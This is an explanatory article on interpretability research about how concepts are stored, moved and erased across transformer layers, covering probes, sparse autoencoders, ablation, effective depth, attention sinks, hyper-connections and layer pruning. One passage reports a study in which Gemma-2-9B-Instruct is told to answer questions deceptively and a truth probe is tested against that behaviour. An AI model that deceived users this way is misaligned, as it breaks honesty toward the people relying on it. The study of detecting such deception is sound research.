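# How concepts persist, change and disappear across the layers of a language model

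## What does it mean for a concept to be present at a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Almost all are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. The vector at a given position starts at the bottom of the stack encoding little more than which token is there, and by the top it encodes a prediction of the next token. In between, properties of the text that no single token carries become readable from the vectors, such as whether a passage is in Spanish, a request is harmful or a statement is false. A concept is a property of this kind that a person can name. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, want to know at which layer a concept appears and what the layers above do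 to it.

A claim such as "the concept is present at layer 20" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Knowing what a layer does makes it easier to see how one can be true without the others.

### The residual stream

At every token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. A layer never replaces that vector. It adds to it, in two steps. First the attention block brings in information from earlier positions. Then the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) computes something new from the vector at a single position, with no access to the others. If $h_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, then

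$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{attention output}_l + \text{MLP output}_l.$$

Applying the rule repeatedly gives the stream at any depth: the original token vector plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks below have added. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream on its way into each block.)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described what this sum implies in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Suppose layer 3 adds a vector $v$ that marks the passage as Spanish. At layer 30, $v$ is still a term in the sum, so layer 30 can read it directly without the layers in between passing it along. But a later layer can also remove the mark by adding $-v$. If it adds $-v + w$ instead, the concept survives along a new direction $w$, and a researcher who keeps measuring along $v$ will wrongly conclude that the model has dropped it.

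Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in the weights of trained models. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads attend mainly to their own position and write back the negative of what they read. A plausible reason for deletion is that the stream gets crowded. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have 100 MLP neurons for every dimension they can write to.

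### Reading the stream and changing it

Take a stream with only two dimensions, and let the vector at some position be $h = (3, 4)$. Suppose the model marks Spanish text along the direction $d = (1, 0)$. Then $d$ is a *feature*, a direction that stands for a concept, and its strength in $h$ is the projection $d \cdot h = 3$.

Researchers don't know $d$ in advance, but they can look for it with a *linear probe*. They collect vectors from passages labeled Spanish or not Spanish, then fit a classifier that computes $w \cdot h + b$ and outputs "Spanish" when the result is positive. Here the fit might give $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -1.5$. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because researchers can place one at every layer and take measurements without influencing the model.

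A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If the dictionary holds $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, then $(3,4)$ can be written as $3\,(1,0) + 4\,(0,1)$ or as $5\,(0.6, 0.8)$. The usual training objective penalises the sum of the coefficients, which is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so the SAE tends towards the second, which does not include the Spanish direction. The directions an SAE finds are a hypothesis about the model's features and need to be tested.

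Testing means intervening. *Ablation* removes a direction from the stream:

$$h - \frac{h \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d = (0, 4).$$

*Steering* adds a multiple of $d$ to $h$, so steering with strength 2 gives $h + 2d = (5, 4)$. The model then continues from the altered vector, and the researcher observes the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the model answered 8. The word "spider" appears nowhere in the prompt or the output, but when the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction at intermediate layers, the answer changed to 6.

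All of these tools rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that concepts correspond to directions. In its strong form, every activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), rejects the strong form and treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts lie on curved surfaces, and others spread over several interacting subspaces. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that probes for syntax need a quadratic geometry. The argument for still keeping probes linear is that a sufficiently flexible probe can compute the concept by itself, so its success would reveal little about the layer.

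### Four claims that sound alike

With these tools in hand, the four meanings of "present" are:

- Information: some function, however complicated, recovers the concept from the layer's activations.
- Linear availability: a linear probe recovers it on held-out data, above suitable baselines.
- Direction: the concept lies along the same direction as it did at an earlier layer.
- Use: the model's output depends on it.

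It takes very little for the claim about information to be true. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard assumptions about initialisation and training, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. They also compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found no two identical vectors in any layer of any model they tried. Their algorithm reconstructs the prompt from the vectors at all positions of one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long.

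Any concept that the input text determines can, in principle, be recovered from every layer. When a probe fails to find it, missing information is almost never the reason. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, the difficulty lies in the computation needed to extract the concept.

Nor can a deeper layer add information about the input. The vectors at layer $l+1$, taken over all positions together, are a function of the vectors at layer $l$. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then says that for any concept $C$

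$$I(C; H_{l+1}) \le I(C; H_l),$$

where $H_l$ stands for all the vectors at layer $l$ and $I$ for mutual information. Yet probes often do better higher up. Alain and Bengio put probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier with a residual stream of its own, and watched the error in predicting the image's class fall from 0.94 after the first residual block to 0.31 after the last.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolved the apparent contradiction with a definition. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors. Let $L_{\text{with}}$ be the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach when it predicts the concept $C$ from the activations $H_l$, and $L_{\text{without}}$ the lowest it can reach with no input at all. The usable information is the improvement:

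$$\text{usable information} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}.$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers, it is the quantity a linear probe estimates. For example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text does, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain text. Decrypting the message makes more of its information usable without adding any, and layers can do the same. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) argues that the vectors of BERT, an early transformer, contain exactly the same information as the sentence but are far more useful in practice.

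The definition also helps prevent us from inferring hidden knowledge from an unfair comparison. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) describes a model that generates human movement. A linear probe on its last layer predicts the balance of the finished motion more accurately than a calculation from the model's current estimate of that motion. Because the estimate comes from that same layer, a fair test has to use equally flexible readouts for the layer and the estimate.

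### A worked example: does a equal b?

Suppose two features have values $a$ and $b$, each $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common. The concept is "$a$ equals $b$". The residual stream holds both values, so it contains all the information needed to determine whether they are equal.

A linear probe computes $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$. This score averages $c$ over both the two matching cases and the two non-matching cases. For any weights, a random matching case outscores a random non-matching one exactly half the time, if ties count as half. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a probe, sets both weights to zero and gives every input a probability of 50%, so the linearly usable information is zero bits.

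Now let an MLP block with two neurons add a third number to the stream,

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b),$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ equals $b$? | $a+b$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | yes | $2$ | $2$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | no | $0$ | $0$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | no | $0$ | $0$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | yes | $-2$ | $2$ |

A probe that thresholds $m$ at 1 is always right. Linearly usable information has risen from zero to one bit, but mutual information hasn't changed, because $m$ could already be computed from $a$ and $b$.

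On a concept like this, a probe accuracy of 75% is no evidence that the model has compared $a$ with $b$. Before the MLP block acts, the rule "$a+b$ is greater than 1" already gets three of the four cases right, missing only the case where both are $-1$. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 post by Sam Marks, raised the same problem, noting that a probe can reach about 75% by computing an OR.

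When $a$ and $b$ belong to different tokens, the model needs attention to combine them. Suppose $b$ comes after $a$. Before any attention, the vector at $b$'s position does not depend on $a$, so no probe there, linear or nonlinear, can tell whether the two match. Once an attention head copies $a$ to that position, the vector contains the information, but a linear probe can't read it until the MLP block makes it linearly available. The data processing inequality still holds because it applies to all positions together, and a single position can gain a lot of information from the others.

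Marks's post reports that in LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, linear probes can read whether two unrelated features differ, even for pairs where the comparison has no apparent use. One possible explanation in the discussion is interference. If the model computes $a$ in a slightly but systematically different way depending on $b$, a probe can use that variation to detect whether the two differ. The discussion did not settle whether interference fully explains the result. If it explains even part of it, some concepts become linearly available by accident.

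### Same direction, and actual use

Suppose the next layer adds $-m$ to the third coordinate and $+m$ to a fourth. The old probe now outputs zero for every input, but a newly trained probe is still perfect, because the concept is just as linearly available and only its direction has changed. Using the same probe at every layer and training a new one at each layer will therefore give opposite results about the same model, so anyone who claims that a concept "persists" needs to say which method they used. Crosscoders, which are dictionaries that cover several layers at once, are one attempt to follow a concept through such a change.

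Use is harder to establish, and either use or linear availability can occur without the other. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count shapes in synthetic images. They copied the vector at one object's position from a run on a two-object image into a run on a one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although probes on those vectors recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, the probes passed 90% accuracy, but the copying had no effect. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention has by then finished moving the count to the position that produces the answer. We can't tell from one small vision model how common this is in language models, but the result shows that a probe can be most accurate at a layer where the concept no longer matters at that position.

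Language models show a milder form of the same split. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes recovered category relations in all four models it examined, but in Qwen3 14B, editing the corresponding directions had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. Ablating 16 of these overlapping features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Ablating 54 overlapping features flipped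 27%. Over five repetitions with new samples, ablating 16 features flipped an average of 10.5% of answers for the overlapping group and 5.9% for the probe-only group. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but much less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

A null result from ablation also needs careful interpretation. In the worked example, ablating $m$ leaves $a$ and $b$ untouched, so a later MLP block could compute the match again. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that when the output stays the same, a redundant copy or another pathway may have preserved it.

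Whether a model uses a concept also depends on the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally readable in both kinds of task. The model must have had the language available in some form to continue the text, but the swap shows that the continuation did not depend on this particular direction.

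## How much does one layer change the residual stream?

A concept can't change much at a layer that barely changes the residual stream. In large language models, the vectors just before and after a layer are usually very similar, often scoring above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. These scores are not evidence that a layer does little, because each layer adds to the stream and keeps what was already there. The scores would be high even if every layer wrote something entirely new.

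### Four measures of change

Let $f_l$ be everything that layer $l$ adds, attention and MLP together, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l$. The *relative update size* compares the length of the addition with the length of the resulting stream:

$$\frac{\lVert f_l \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} \rVert}.$$

*Cosine similarity* compares directions and ignores lengths:

$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l \rVert \, \lVert h_{l+1} \rVert}.$$

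It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Two other measures compare whole collections of vectors. Run many texts through the model, stack their vectors at layer $l$ as the rows of a matrix $H_l$, and subtract the average row. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_i, H_j) = \frac{\lVert H_j^\top H_i \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_i^\top H_i \rVert_F \, \lVert H_j^\top H_j \rVert_F},$$

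where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is high when texts that resemble each other at one layer also resemble each other at the other. The *linearity score* is the share of the variation at the next layer that the best linear map $A$ can predict:

$$1 - \min_A \frac{\lVert H_l A - H_{l+1} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_{l+1} \rVert_F^2}.$$

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose a layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so that $(3, 4)$ becomes $(-4, 3)$. The cosine is 0, and the update is 1.41 times as long as the stream. Yet CKA and the linearity score both equal 1, because a rotation preserves the distances between texts and is a linear map. Every concept has a new direction, so a probe trained below the layer would fail above it. A high CKA or linearity score is therefore not evidence that concepts keep their directions.

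Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues introduced the linearity score in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024). They found scores of about 0.99 between adjacent layers in models including members of the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. The scores dropped substantially when they subtracted the carried-over part $h_l$ and measured how well a linear map predicts the addition $f_l$ alone. They attribute the high scores partly to the small size of the additions.

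Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with an extra penalty that pushed the cosine similarity between successive layers' states towards 1. The models' linearity scores fell, and the 650-million-parameter model's average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. If similar states meant less computation, the models should have become more linear and probably worse. The researchers hypothesize that the model made up for the lost variety with more nonlinear processing.

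The later paper *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) fits the best linear map to the MLP block's own output, leaving out what the residual stream carries over unchanged. It concludes that a block's linearity comes from training, not from the architecture.

### Why new work can look like no change

Suppose the stream starts empty and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already there. After 16 layers the stream has length $\sqrt{16} = 4$, and after 17 layers it has length $\sqrt{17}$. The two states have 16 additions in common, so their dot product is 16 and

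$$\cos = \frac{16}{\sqrt{16}\,\sqrt{17}} = \sqrt{\frac{16}{17}} \approx 0.97.$$

The seventeenth layer wrote in a direction that no earlier layer had used, yet it turned the vector by only 14 degrees.

CKA and the linearity score behave the same way. Suppose the additions also vary from text to text, by the same amount at each layer and uncorrelated between layers. The CKA between the states after $i$ and $j$ layers (with $i < j$) is then $i/j$, which is 0.94 for $i = 16$ and $j = 17$. A linear map can copy the 16 old additions but cannot predict the new one, so the linearity score is also 16/17, or 0.94.

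| | New orthogonal vector at layer 17 | Rotation by 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Relative update size | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| Cosine | 0.97 | 0 |
| CKA | 0.94 | 1 |
| Linearity score | 0.94 | 1 |

In the same example, the relative size of each update shrinks as the stream grows. All the additions have the same length, but the second layer's is 71% as long as the resulting stream, while the 64th layer's is only 12.5% as long. A small relative update deep in a model may therefore mean only that the stream has become long.

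Real models show a similar decline. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports an average relative update size of 0.54 for the 12-layer Pythia-160M, 0.29 for the 40-layer OLMo-2-13B and 0.18 for the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. Equal orthogonal additions would give averages of 0.47, 0.28 and 0.23. Real additions are neither equal nor orthogonal, but the comparison suggests that accumulation could account for much of the difference between shallow and deep models. The paper also cites Csordás, Manning and Potts's finding that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 contribute far less than layers in the first half.

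### Effective depth

The main contribution of Gahtan and colleagues is a single number for how varied a model's successive states are, with the orthogonal example as its yardstick. They ran 10,000 web passages through sixteen models with between 70 million and 27 billion parameters. For each passage they averaged the vectors over all tokens, and they then computed the CKA between every pair of layers. They define the *effective depth* of a model with $L$ layers through a weighted sum over the distances between layers, which simplifies to

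$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{CKA}(H_i, H_j)}.$$

The effective depth is 1 divided by the average CKA over all $L^2$ pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. If all the states are identical, the average and the effective depth are both 1. If the CKA between different layers is always 0, only the $L$ self-pairs contribute, and the effective depth is $L$.

For orthogonal additions, the CKA values $i/j$ sum to $L(L+1)/2$ over all pairs. Dividing $L^2$ by that sum gives

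$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is below 2 however many layers there are. In a 32-layer model it is 1.94. Someone who read this number as a count of working layers would conclude that 30 of the 32 were idle, although each of them had written something new.

Fifteen of the sixteen models fall below even this reference, by 21% to 44%. A selection:

| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Orthogonal reference | Gap |
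|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 26% below |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 21% below |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 24% below |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 44% below |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 1.18 | 1.95 | 40% below |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 32% below |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 18% above |

To find the cause of the gap, Gahtan and colleagues made the reference more realistic one step at a time. They first gave its additions the unequal sizes measured in real layers, but all sixteen models were still below it. They then included the token vector that a real stream starts from and that persists through the stack, which didn't close the gap either. When they also included the measured correlations between the additions of different layers, all sixteen models were above the reference. So the gap comes largely from correlated updates. When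 one layer's additions differ between two texts, other layers' additions tend to differ in a matching way. The models end up above the last reference because their states are more varied than the average correlations alone would predict.

Correlated updates could mean that layers repeat each other's work, or that many layers refine the same estimate in small steps. Effective depth can't distinguish these two cases. CKA ignores rotations, so it can't show whether the correlated updates point in the same direction.

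Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading a low effective depth as unused depth, and their comparison with untrained networks supports the warning. They measured nine of the architectures with random weights and got values in the same low range as after training. For Qwen3.5-27B, effective depth divided by the number of layers was 0.022 with random weights and 0.021 with trained ones. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, shifted this ratio by at most 0.002 in the three models they compared, so the measure barely reflects whatever such training does to concepts like harmfulness.

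They also tested directly whether carrying the old stream forward keeps effective depth low. In a 12-layer model trained on Shakespeare's text, they multiplied the carried-over stream by a factor $\gamma$ before every addition. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.75 made no clear difference to effective depth. Lowering it to 0.5 and 0.25 raised effective depth to 1.3 and 2.8 times its normal value, but the model then learned little more than how often each character occurs. They found no way to make this small model's states much more varied without ruining its training.

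What the output loses without a given layer is a separate question, which needs experiments that skip layers.

### How the first token distorts the measures

In many models, one token's vector grows hundreds or thousands of times longer than the rest. Researchers call these outliers *massive activations*. They usually occur at the first token, often a special marker that opens every text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the length of this token's vector jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the outliers occur only in intermediate layers, so they disappear before the output.

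One likely function of the long vector is to let attention heads do nothing. A head must spread a fixed total of attention across the tokens it can read from. If none of them is useful, it can attend to the first token, which contributes almost nothing when copied. Researchers call a token used this way an *attention sink*.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved what one such token does to the geometry of a layer. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then the strongest single direction accounts for at least

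$$\frac{M}{M+R}$$

of the total squared length. Take 499 tokens of length 1 and a first token of length 1,000. The share is at least 99.95%, so the layer appears to use a single dimension, even if the 499 ordinary vectors are as varied as ever.

In LLaMA3 8B, deleting what the first layer's MLP block adds to the first token kept that token's vector no more than twice as long as the others. It also kept the entropy of the layer's vectors, which is low when a few directions dominate, at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of letting it drop to 0.02.

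The linearity score has the same problem because it also sums squared lengths. With the lengths above, a linear map that predicted the first token perfectly and the other 499 not at all would still score about 0.9995. A cosine averaged over tokens is much safer because it weights every token equally.

Gahtan and colleagues averaged the vectors within each passage, but this doesn't remove the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B the first token's vector reaches 310 times the ordinary length, and when they used only the second token of each passage, the model's gap below the reference grew from 24% to 41%. Gemma-3-12B, the only model above the reference, moved to 34% below it when they scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging. With that correction, all sixteen models are below the reference. A plausible reason is that a spike present at only some layers makes those layers look more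 different from the others than the remaining tokens would.

Design choices can shrink the spikes. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the largest single coordinate in Pythia-410M is 17,536, at the first token, compared with 378 in a version with a learned gate on the attention output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) finds that the average largest value drops by 60% when a small model uses a weighted selection of earlier outputs instead of a running sum over layers. Attention to the sink did not fall, so the sink doesn't depend on the full size of the spike. Two models can therefore get different similarity scores because of one token, even if their layers do the same amount of computation on the others.

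### Models with several residual streams

Some recent models no longer have a single residual stream. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed giving each token several parallel streams, commonly four. If $X_l$ is a matrix with one stream per row, a block $F$ updates it by

$$X_{l+1} = B X_l + w\,F(r X_l).$$

The read weights $r$ combine the streams into one input for the block. The write weights $w$ distribute the block's output over the streams, and the matrix $B$ mixes the old streams with each other. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual update.

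Zhu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the inputs of successive layers in OLMo-1B, with and without hyper-connections. The similarity was clearly lower and varied more with hyper-connections, which they take as a sign that each layer has more impact. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that successive layers can read different streams, so their inputs can differ even when none of the streams has changed much.

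Large released models have since adopted hyper-connections. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models that uses *manifold-constrained* hyper-connections, in which the entries of $B$ are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1. Mixing can then redistribute what the streams hold but cannot amplify it.

Small models often make poor use of the extra streams. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, trained four-stream models with about 120 and 360 million parameters. In the smaller one, which they analysed most closely, a single stream came to supply most of each block's input and receive most of its output. From layer 4 onwards, most of the features found by a crosscoder were also strongest in that stream. They call this *stream collapse*. All four streams start as identical copies, and they attribute the collapse to a small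 early advantage that compounds, because a stream that receives more output grows longer and later blocks then read more from it. Giving each stream its own learned scaling at the start reduced the imbalance and improved the model's predictions.

Mixing between streams also faded after the earliest layers. When Alimaskina and colleagues replaced five of every six mixing matrices with the identity matrix, which leaves each stream unchanged, the smaller model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell slightly, from 26.2 to 25.9. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) also finds almost no exchange between streams in a 28-layer model with 750 million parameters.

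Full collapse does not seem inevitable in large models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers, in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* A typical block relies on about two of the four streams, and the dominant stream changes with depth. The streams also stay distinct, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 between them. Keeping only the three largest read or write weights for each token raised perplexity by less than 3%, while keeping only two raised it by 12% to 14%.

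Mixing in DeepSeek-V4-Flash happens mainly in the lower half. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing the mixing matrices in layers 0 to 21 with the identity raised perplexity by 41%, while doing the same in layers 22 to 42 raised it by 1.9%. Fixing each early matrix at its average raised perplexity by only 0.2%, so the early mixing hardly needs to adapt to the token.

As with layers, a high similarity score between two streams doesn't show that they have the same function. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams. At middle depth, the streams form two groups, with high CKA similarity within each group. The researchers set two streams to zero at a time, then restored one of them. For streams 1 and 3, restoring only stream 3 undid 82% of the damage to the model's predictions on average, while restoring only stream 1 undid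 67%. The model can depend more on one of these two streams than the other even in layers where their CKA similarity is high.

In such a model, "the residual stream at layer 20" is four vectors, and a concept may be readable in one of them and absent from the others. If the next block reads mostly from a different stream, the concept is stored at that layer but has little effect there. In the upper half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the streams hardly mix, the concept would have little effect until a block read from the stream that contains it. A probe trained on all four streams together tests whether the concept is still stored, and a probe trained on the combined input $rX_l$ tests whether it reaches the next block.

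## What is lost when a layer is skipped or moved?

The most direct way to learn what a layer contributes is to run the model without it. This is possible because the residual stream still carries the output of earlier layers to later ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely worsened a transformer's predictions. Experiments in 2016 had found the same tolerance in image classifiers with a residual stream, but not in similar networks without one.

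A model can still perform well after a layer is deleted, even if that layer normally does useful work. Other layers may do similar work, later layers may compensate for the loss, or the test may not require what the deleted layer does.

### Ways to disturb the stack

Skipping layer $s$ means setting $h_{s+1} = h_s$. All later layers then receive a stream that lacks the skipped layer's addition $f_s$, so their additions change too.

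Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1. Layer 1 adds 2, and layer 2 adds half of whatever it reads.

| Intervention | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 \to 3 \to 4.5$ | 4.5 |
| Skip layer 1 | $1 \to 1.5$ | 1.5 |
| Swap the two layers | $1 \to 1.5 \to 3.5$ | 3.5 |
| Replace layer 1 with a copy of layer 2 | $1 \to 1.5 \to 2.25$ | 2.25 |

If layer 1 is skipped, the model loses the 2 that layer 1 added and the 1 that layer 2 added by using layer 1's output, for a total loss of 3. Swapping the two layers loses only 1, because both still run but layer 2 can no longer use layer 1's output.

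To separate a layer's own addition from its influence on later layers, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much skipping layer $s$ changes the addition of a later layer $l$:

$$\frac{\lVert f_l - \bar f_l \rVert}{\lVert f_l \rVert},$$

where $\bar f_l$ is the addition in the run with the skip. In the example this is $(1.5 - 0.5)/1.5 = 0.67$. They also used a local version, in which they subtract $f_s$ only from what layer $l$ reads and leave the layers in between as they were. A large change then means that layer $l$ reads $f_s$ directly, not through a chain of other layers.

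Swapping two layers and replacing one with a copy of the other can give different results about which layers are expendable. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured how far each intervention shifted a model's predictions, and found that swapping never shifted them more than replacement did. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests identified different layers for deletion, and deleting those chosen by the swap test did several times less harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the tests worked equally well for choosing which layers to delete.

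The geometric measures are even weaker guides to which layer to delete. Garcia used CKA to choose one layer of Qwen3-8B, and deleting its choice, layer 7, raised perplexity by 9.6%. Deleting layer 17, which the swap test selected, raised perplexity by 2.5%.

### Early pruning results and the four stages of inference

Interest in skipping layers grew in 2024, mainly because smaller models are cheaper to run. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) looked for the block of layers whose input and output vectors formed the smallest angle. They deleted that block and repaired some of the damage with a little more training. Llama-2-70B could lose about half of its layers before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, collapsed. Mistral 7B could lose about 35%, and the Qwen models of the time about 20%.

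*ShortGPT* (2024) similarly reports that a model kept up to about 90% of its performance after about a quarter of its parameters were removed. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ShortGPT's criterion, Block Influence, as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output.

The deleted layers did affect other results, however. Scores on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and HellaSwag (common-sense completions) fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. Even after repair, the error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily with the number of missing layers. On MMLU, a model only needs to rank the right option above three others, so its probabilities can get much worse before its score falls.

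Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbours in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models typically kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swapping did less harm than deletion. Disturbing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. From these and other measurements, they proposed that inference has four stages:

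| Stage | Approximate depth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization: joining tokens into words and names | First layers | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deletion is ruinous |
| Feature engineering: building up concepts | Up to the middle | Probes improve, but the next-token prediction hardly advances |
| Prediction ensembling: turning concepts into candidate tokens | From the middle | Neurons that promote particular tokens multiply, peaking near 85% depth |
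| Residual sharpening: removing what the prediction doesn't need | Last layers | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that averages over many tokens may hide that some kinds of token follow different paths. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, also found that the middle layers are uniform and those at either end are more distinctive. Their models tolerated running layers in parallel on some kinds of problem.

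Similar boundaries appear in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, skipped or repeated every contiguous block of its 36 layers. Accuracy on a harder version of MMLU collapsed whenever the block included layers from both sides of layer 6. Skipping layers past layer 25 made little difference. Running layers 18–22 twice slightly improved the score, so at least some middle layers can usefully process their own output.

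### What the second half of the model does

Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems and repeated many of the tests on other Llama 3.1 models and on Qwen 3. In the 70B model, the size of each layer's addition relative to the stream is fairly steady through the first half. It then drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. Growth of the stream alone would make this ratio shrink gradually, so it probably doesn't explain such a sudden drop.

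The direction of the additions changes at the same point. The cosine similarity between $f_l$ and the stream is negative through much of the first half and positive in the second. Csordás and colleagues read this as a shift from erasing features to strengthening them. They caution that if a layer erases one feature while writing an unrelated one, the cosine reflects only the erasure.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers but changed the model's output about as much. So the late layers matter to the prediction but depend little on each other. In the local test, direct dependence was concentrated in a few pairs of layers, and the two layers in a pair were not necessarily close together.

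They then skipped layers only at tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effects only at later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model now had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. So in Llama 3.1, a concept generally has to be in the residual stream by about the middle layer to influence later tokens. A probe may still read the concept more accurately at 80% depth, but what the late layers add to that reading mostly affects the current prediction.

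The pattern is weaker in Qwen 3, and Qwen 3 32B is a clear exception. Its early layers add less than its late ones and hardly build on earlier tokens' results. Integration across tokens starts around layer 40, and a single layer moves most of the accumulated information to later tokens. So a rule about relative depth that holds in Llama can fail in a model with a very similar basic design.

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether problems with more steps use deeper layers. If a model solves a problem by composing intermediate results, the later steps should happen higher up. They summarised where the work happens in a *depth score*,

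$$d = \sum_l l \, \frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m},$$

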